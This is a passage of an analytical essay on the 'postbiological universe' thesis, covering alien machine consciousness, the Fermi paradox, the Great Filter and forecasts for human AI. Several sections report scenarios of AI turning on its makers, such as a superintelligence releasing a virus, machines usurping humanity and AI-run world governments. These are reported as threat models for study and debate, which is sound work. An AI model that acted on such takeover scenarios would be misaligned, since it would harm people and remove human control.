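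In her 2017 reply, Schneider points to the octopus, which apparently has more neurons in its arms than in its brain and can move the arms without central direction. An alien AI might be less centralized still. Even if it had a global workspace, only some ways of building one might produce experience. She accepts that an exact copy of the brain's causal workings in another material could be conscious, but asks why anyone would go to the trouble. She compares this to building a gold sphere the size of Venus, which an advanced civilization could presumably do but she bets none ever will. This is a strong point against assuming that engineers would recreate consciousness by accident, but it has less force against BISAs, whose makers set out to copy a brain.

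Schneider proposes testing whether silicon can support consciousness by replacing part of a person's brain with a chip, in an area that supports conscious functions such as attention, and seeing whether any experience disappears. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object that the test has an "audience problem". It is supposed to convince people who doubt that silicon can support consciousness, but those people should also doubt a patient with a silicon implant who reports that nothing has changed.

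By November 2025 Schneider was dividing AI systems by what they are made of. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she holds that chatbots are not conscious, and that they claim to be because their training data is full of humans talking about their feelings. She writes that AI grown from living neurons already has at least a basic level of consciousness. She puts neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's processes more closely than ordinary chips do, in a "Grey Zone" where current science can't tell, though later in the same piece she puts the living systems there too. She thinks consciousness in a nonbiological system depends on the physics of the hardware, including quantum coherence, the fragile coordination between particles that quantum computers use.

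Davies expects designed intelligence to grow from modified living cells, the kind of system Schneider now thinks most likely to be conscious. On this view, a silicon superintelligence, which she had thought the more probable kind of alien, is a much weaker candidate for consciousness.

### The argument from mediocrity

In May 2026, Schwitzgebel (2026) announced a new paper on his blog, written with the philosopher Jeremy Pober. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that consciousness does not depend on one particular material. They reason from three premises:

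1. The universe contains, over its whole history, at least a thousand species with sophisticated behavior, meaning complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.
2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.

A thousand species is a cautious estimate, since it amounts to one for every billion galaxies in the observable universe. The evidence for the second premise comes from chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a set of twenty amino acids, but there are about 10^54 possible sets, and thousands of them look at least as good. Other environments may favor other ingredients. In sulfuric acid, which forms the clouds of Venus, living things might use silicon where life on Earth uses nitrogen and phosphorus, although replacing carbon chains with silicon chains looks almost impossible.

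The third premise rests on Pober and Schwitzgebel's Copernican Principle of Consciousness, the idea that among entities with sophisticated behavior, humans are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness. Astronomers assume that our part of the universe is nothing special unless they find evidence otherwise, and the principle applies the same assumption to minds. If only 2% of the thousand species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. So suppose that 20%, or 200 species, are conscious. It would be odd if all 200 happened to share our chemistry.

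The older case for conscious machines relies on imagining neurons replaced by chips that work identically. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that this is probably impossible, and their argument does not depend on it. A neuron responds to blood flow, to gases that drift through its membrane and to tens of thousands of ion channels, so only another neuron is likely to do exactly the same job. Human consciousness may therefore need something very like a human brain. They conclude only that other kinds of consciousness could exist in other materials.

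Davies, who thinks we are probably alone, would reject the first premise. Even if the premises hold, they are about creatures that evolved, and the two philosophers disagree about computer chips. Pober would assume that chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude them. In their companion paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, they withhold the assumption of consciousness from machines designed to imitate its outward signs. An alien machine built for some other purpose would not obviously fall under that exception, and a BISA copies the inner workings of a brain rather than the outward signs of consciousness.

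The principle is a problem for Schneider if Dick's numbers are roughly right. If machine civilizations outnumber biological ones a million to one and none of the machines feel anything, conscious beings would be extremely rare among intelligent ones, and humans would have been lucky in a way that we should not assume under the principle. She could answer that only a conscious being can wonder about its luck, so humans would find themselves conscious however rare consciousness was. Carter reasoned the same way about the early start of life on Earth. This answer weakens the argument that the machines are conscious, but it gives no evidence that they are not.

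Consciousness might also affect how the machines behave. Schneider suggests that a conscious superintelligence could recognize experience in us and value us for it, much as people recoil from killing a chimpanzee but not from eating an apple. A machine that felt nothing would lack that reason to spare us. However, humans know that pigs feel pain and still eat them, so a machine's consciousness may not protect us much.

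### Where the machines would be

Postbiological machines would not need planets, and Dick expects them to prefer living elsewhere. They could roam the galaxy or send probes that copy themselves as they go. They might well use radio among themselves, since something that lives for millions of years can easily tolerate an exchange that takes a thousand. But Dick sees little reason for them to address beginners like us, and humans might be able only to eavesdrop on signals meant for others. He thinks the machines would rather listen than send, because young civilizations are a source of new knowledge. They may study such civilizations as anthropologists study human origins, in which case the machines could be closer than we think. He therefore wants SETI to put more work into composing messages for machines to read.

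Shostak looks for places with plenty of energy and matter, such as the neighborhoods of young, hot stars and the centers of galaxies. His other candidates, according to *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010), include black holes and Bok globules, which are small, dark clouds of very cold gas and dust. Cold is useful for computing because erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer at 10 degrees above absolute zero could therefore, in principle, erase about thirty times as many bits for the same energy as one at room temperature.

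Quill's *Book Review* of *The Eerie Silence* for *Science News* mentions Davies' example of a quantum computer in the coldest reaches of the galaxy. Cold would suit such a computer because heat disturbs the delicate states it relies on. Shostak's hot stars and Davies' cold space are partly compatible, because a large computer needs both a source of energy and somewhere to dump its heat. But astronomers would have to point their telescopes in different directions to search for each, and a machine that ran on very little power in the dark would be almost impossible to see.

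Shostak also describes competition between such machines as "winner take all". If a machine can redesign itself, a small head start may grow into a permanent lead. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's 2016 essay thought that a six-hour head start might be enough. Schwitzgebel replied that dominating the Earth falls far short of suppressing every rival within reach of one's signals. But one civilization's head start over another is more likely to be millions of years, roughly the time it would take to spread across the galaxy. If the winner did spread, the galaxy would contain one dominant machine instead of the large population Dick expects, and that machine should have arrived here by now. So either no machine has won, or the winner prefers not to spread.

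Given this uncertainty, Davies recommends in his SETI Institute paper that scientists check any existing database, whether astronomical, biological or geological, for traces of alien technology. This is cheap, but it can tempt researchers to explain any gap in physics with aliens. Davies suggested, for example, that aliens might have collected the magnetic monopoles, particles that theory predicts but nobody has found. The physicist Richard Carrigan, reviewing Davies' book, preferred the usual explanation that the rapid expansion of the early universe spread monopoles too thin to find.

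Schneider thinks it is hubris to predict the energy needs of a civilization millions of years ahead of ours. She is more concerned about what happens if one notices us. In 1974, Drake and Sagan used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message toward a star cluster, and some researchers want to send stronger messages to nearby stars. In the Nautilus essay, she calls this reckless. She thinks most advanced civilizations would probably ignore us, but one hostile superintelligence among millions could be catastrophic. She would wait to send messages until humans can be confident that superintelligent AI poses no threat to them.

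Supporters of sending messages reply that Earth's radio and radar signals are already detectable. Schneider answers that these signals are weak and soon fade into the galaxy's natural noise. That may hide us from a distant civilization that isn't paying attention. But if Dick is right that the machines listen closely and may be nearby, they could detect even these signals, and not sending messages would protect us much less than Schneider hopes.

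## What the thesis can and cannot say about the future of human AI

All four authors reason from human computing to alien minds. Dick, Shostak and Schneider also gave rough dates for what they expected to happen on Earth, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

### The forecasts for Earth

Dick allows about 1,000 years from the first electronic computers to a postbiological civilization. The forecasters he relied on expected human-level machines much sooner. Moravec wrote in 1988 that machines would match human complexity within a century. The physicist Frank Tipler wrote in 1994 that a machine as intelligent as a human should be possible in "thirty-odd years", which is about now. Dick's conclusion would still hold if both forecasts were wrong by centuries.

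Shostak expected general AI around the middle of this century. In a 2016 talk, he cited Kurzweil's date of 2045 and added that it would make no difference if the date were 2100, 2150 or 2250 (Wall, 2016, *Electronic E.T.*, Space.com). He thought people would attach AI to their bodies for a while and then drop the biological part, as someone might put an engine in a horse before deciding to build a car. Schneider expected people to link their brains directly to the internet in less than 50 years.

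Davies gives no date beyond "very soon" and describes three possible futures. In the first, people decide on ethical grounds not to enhance themselves and agree to let designed intelligence take charge. In the second, they modify their brains and bodies, then let designed intelligence manage the enhancements. This makes them superhuman but inferior to the designed intelligence. In the third, enhanced humans and designed intelligence merge. He describes no future in which people keep control of designed intelligence or decide against building it.

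The thesis's dates have held up well. AI systems in late 2026 match or outdo skilled people at many kinds of intellectual work, though they are less dependable at physical tasks. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2025) wrote that human-level AI might arrive before the end of the decade. If it does, it will come about 130 years after radio, near the short end of the "century or two" that Shostak gave in his introduction to the SETI Institute papers.

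The forecasts of how AI would develop have been less accurate. Shostak and Schneider expected people to merge with computers along the way, and Davies expected engineers to grow circuits from living cells. The leading AI systems are programs separate from people, run on silicon chips, and learned largely from human writing. They have picked up human concepts without copying a human brain, so they don't quite fit either Schneider's BISA or a mind designed from scratch.

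Dick's timetable also includes launching the machines into space, where humanity has made less progress. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, notes that SpaceX unveiled a satellite data center with about 120 kilowatts of computing in June 2026, ahead of an application for up to a million of them. But no existing system can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from machinery that can, which would still be well within Dick's 1,000 years.

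Davies and Schneider have lately focused more on what kind of minds these will be than on when they will arrive. In November 2025, Davies recorded an episode of the Beyond Center's *FUTURES Podcast* on "quantum intelligence". According to the episode's announcement, he discussed how quantum physics and AI together might challenge existing ideas about consciousness and life. He had suggested ten years earlier that designed circuits might use quantum effects. Schneider was also writing in November 2025 about which existing AI systems might be conscious.

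### Why the thesis cannot support the forecasts

The claim that advanced civilizations become postbiological came from forecasts about humans, so it can't serve as independent evidence that humans probably will too. Dick describes his conclusion as the result of applying the Intelligence Principle, and the insights of Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler, to the entire universe. If those three were wrong about computers, Dick's case for alien machines is weaker, and nobody has observed any alien machines that we could use to correct the error.

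Human AI can also provide evidence about the thesis. Progress in AI since 2003 makes the thesis more plausible, because a step that Dick could only forecast has now partly happened on Earth, although Earth is the only case we can observe.

The agreement among the four is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they cite one another and some of them share outside sources. Dick and Shostak both relied on Kurzweil. The astronomer Martin Rees also cites Kurzweil in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, written with Mario Livio for Scientific American. Garrett borrows Kurzweil's assumption of exponential growth and calls it reasonable to assume that any existing aliens have already made the transition. The forecasts of all these writers are therefore not fully independent.

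Discovering an alien machine or an ancient civilization that had stayed biological would provide independent evidence. So far, the only evidence from beyond Earth is that astronomers have found no other civilizations.

### The great filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, asked what this silence implies about our future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. They run from a suitable star system through self-copying molecules, cells, sex, animals and tool use to the present human stage, and then to colonization. Nothing among the billion trillion stars in view seems to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. The great filter is his name for whatever makes the sequence so improbable.

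Humanity has already been lucky if the hard steps are behind us, but if they are ahead, something stops nearly every civilization like ours. Hanson therefore regards signs of alien life as probably bad news, because the easier it was to get this far, the worse our chances of going further. Davies would welcome a second origin of life as evidence that we have company, while for Hanson it would rule out one of the more comforting explanations of the silence, that life rarely begins.

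An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would not explain the silence, although Bostrom once included AI in a list of possible filters ahead of us. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) points out that such an AI would itself be the kind of expanding presence that nobody has seen. If it had reached us, we would probably not be here to look for it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits Katja Grace with first making this argument in 2010.

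Lewis infers that two common fears conflict. The more confident people are that the Great Filter lies ahead, the less they should worry about AI that kills its makers and expands. Those who think such AI is the main danger should conclude that civilizations like ours are rare, since otherwise we would see some of their machines.

None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis allows that a planet's chance of producing intelligent life might be one in a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros), while an intelligent species might have only a one in ten chance of surviving its own AI. If intelligent life were that rare, the sky would be empty however likely species were to survive their AI. An AI that spread through space with its makers' approval should also be visible. The silence is therefore evidence about whether AI expands, but we can't use it to tell whether machines turned on their makers or served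 them.

To be the Great Filter, AI would have to end a civilization and then not expand into space itself. Even that might only delay expansion. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that if a disaster spared enough life, Earth would have another 1.5 billion years to evolve an intelligent species again. He is roughly as worried that a world government might forbid expansion because it fears that distant colonies would outgrow it. A government run by AI might be able to enforce such a ban for much longer than a human one.

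### Garrett's two explanations

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI could explain why we have found no signs of alien civilisations. He argues that AI develops faster than space travel. Superintelligence may be a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. Until then, a species has nowhere to retreat to if AI goes wrong. Garrett describes two ways this could happen. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence might later decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a virus to kill them.

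Garrett concludes that L, the lifetime of a communicating civilization, is about 100 to 200 years. Under optimistic assumptions about biology, the other factors in the Drake equation give one new civilization per century. Multiplying that rate by L gives one or two civilizations in the galaxy at any time, so the failure of searches would not be surprising.

A nuclear war could destroy people and machines together, but a superintelligence that released a virus would survive it. Garrett writes that both the biological and the postbiological civilization would perish, but he doesn't say what would destroy the postbiological one. He also grants that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. The same objection appeared on the interstellar travel blog Centauri Dreams, as a question about what happens to the machines once their makers have gone.

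The result also depends on optimistic assumptions about biology. Garrett notes that biologists favor values many orders of magnitude lower. If civilizations arose a million times less often, the galaxy would contain only 0.1 of them on average, even if they lasted ten million years. We would then not need AI to explain why we have detected no civilizations. And if L is below 200 years, Dick is also wrong, because his postbiological universe requires civilizations that last much longer.

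By 2025, Garrett had a more cheerful proposal, in which civilizations survive but soon become undetectable. A technology has to reach a certain level before astronomers on Earth could notice it, and at some higher level it becomes something they would not recognize. The time in between is:

detection window = doubling time × log₂(highest detectable level / lowest detectable level)

Garrett guesses that a technology improves about a million-fold across this range, which takes about 20 doublings. If it doubles every 25 years, as he estimates for the later twentieth century, the window is about 500 years. If machines make it double every year, the window is only about 20 years. Human radio partly fits the pattern, since in less than 50 years it has gone from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of weak, directional devices.

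This explains missing radio signals better than it explains missing large-scale engineering. Any computer, however advanced, must shed heat, and Garrett himself recommends searching for waste heat from very large structures. His two papers together show how little we can infer about our future from the silence. He used it in 2024 to argue that AI needs urgent regulation because it may kill us within two centuries, and in 2025 to suggest that civilizations like ours may last for a very long time.

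### Quiet machines

Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, thinks AI makes the silence harder to explain. Tomaswick (2026) covered his preprint for a wider audience in a Universe Today article, *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. Despite that headline, Ivliev explains the silence by proposing that no old, stable civilization within reach of us ever developed industry in space that AI could run and extend by itself.

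He argues that any civilization that got so far could easily send something here. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as a square kilometer of solar collector near Earth receives in nine hours. The probe could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. At one launch a year, a program could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years in 10,000 years.

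The motive for sending backups elsewhere would be insurance. Ivliev holds that backups are rational whenever the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value a civilization places on surviving it, is greater than the cost of sending them, and that this cost is tiny for a civilization with automated space industry. This comparison leaves out the danger from the backups themselves. Ivliev would limit how far the probes can copy themselves, but a distant colony that kept improving might still become a rival, which is what Hanson's world government feared.

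Rees and Livio, in Scientific American, are less puzzled by the silence. They argue that machines not shaped by natural selection need not be aggressive and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation. Ivliev replies to views of this kind that every civilization would have to refuse to expand, since a single exception could seed a large region. Hanson had earlier argued that even contemplative machines would probably want more matter and energy for their computers, which is a good reason to doubt that all of them would stay at home.

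Ivliev's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He treats the absence of alien objects in the solar system as informative, but he also expects the probes to be small, scattered and mostly dormant, and says that searches for such objects remain underdeveloped. Without a thorough search, we couldn't easily tell a solar system with a few dormant probes from one with none.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much we can learn about AI from the silence. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that AI usually expands visibly and a 50% chance that it stays quiet. "Quiet" includes both machines that perish with their makers and machines that stay at home.

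If civilizations are common, the probability of silence is 0.05 if AI expands and 0.8 if it stays quiet. If civilizations are rare, silence is certain either way. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance they are rare. The probability of silence is then:

- If AI expands: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525
- If AI stays quiet: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, the updated chance that AI expands is 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.9), or about 37%. The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs about rarity.

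| Initial chance that civilizations are rare | Silence if AI expands | Silence if AI stays quiet | Updated chance that AI expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.8 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 99% | 0.9905 | 0.998 | 49.8% |

In the middle row, the silence also raises the chance that civilizations are rare from 50% to 70%. In the last row, we learn almost nothing about AI from the silence, because an empty galaxy is silent whatever machines tend to do. The last row is roughly Davies' position, since he thinks we are probably alone. Williams (2026) reports in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* that the astronomer David Kipping recently offered a new version of the argument that the silence means civilizations are rare.

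Dick and Shostak are closer to the top row. If they are right that civilizations are common, they should doubt that machines usually expand where we can see them. But they could not infer from this whether the makers of those machines were still alive.

### Choice and control

People worried about losing control to machines long before anyone searched for aliens. Dick quotes the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to" machines. MacGowan and Ordway warned of domination a century later. The forecasters Dick relied on disagree about whether machines would take over. Moravec expected machines to usurp humanity, and thought we could take pride in them as our descendants. Kurzweil expected willing people to become software, while Tipler thought machines would improve human lives and did not necessarily foresee a takeover. Dick's definition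 of a postbiological universe could fit any of these outcomes, provided most intelligence ends up artificial.

Dick claims that a society refuses to improve its intelligence "at its own peril." That peril comes from rivals, so an agreement that they could verify would reduce it. Such an agreement could give the society an alternative to domination by its own machines or defeat by someone else's, the only two outcomes Dick's claim seems to allow.

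Such an agreement would be hard to reach. Garrett thinks regulating AI may be impossible, because countries have different priorities, some will be tempted to bend the rules, and researchers are spread across the world. He still considers regulation necessary, and writes that the survival of consciousness in the universe may depend on it. An authority strong enough to enforce the rules could also become the kind of world government Hanson fears.

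Rees and Livio find a future of unfeeling machines bleak, but think we should "surely welcome" the rule of conscious ones. Consciousness alone does not justify that welcome, because a conscious machine could still treat people badly, and it matters whether people agreed to hand over power. Davies at least describes one future in which people agree to give up their dominance.

Schneider complains that astrobiologists rarely ask whether the transition to postbiological intelligence is desirable. They can reasonably skip that question when they study aliens, because nobody on Earth can influence what happened elsewhere millions of years ago, but not when they make forecasts about humans. Shostak writes in the SETI Institute introduction that "we are engineering our successors", and people could still decide to do that differently. Alien societies would have faced the same decision, so anyone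 estimating how many became postbiological also has to consider how many would have wanted to.
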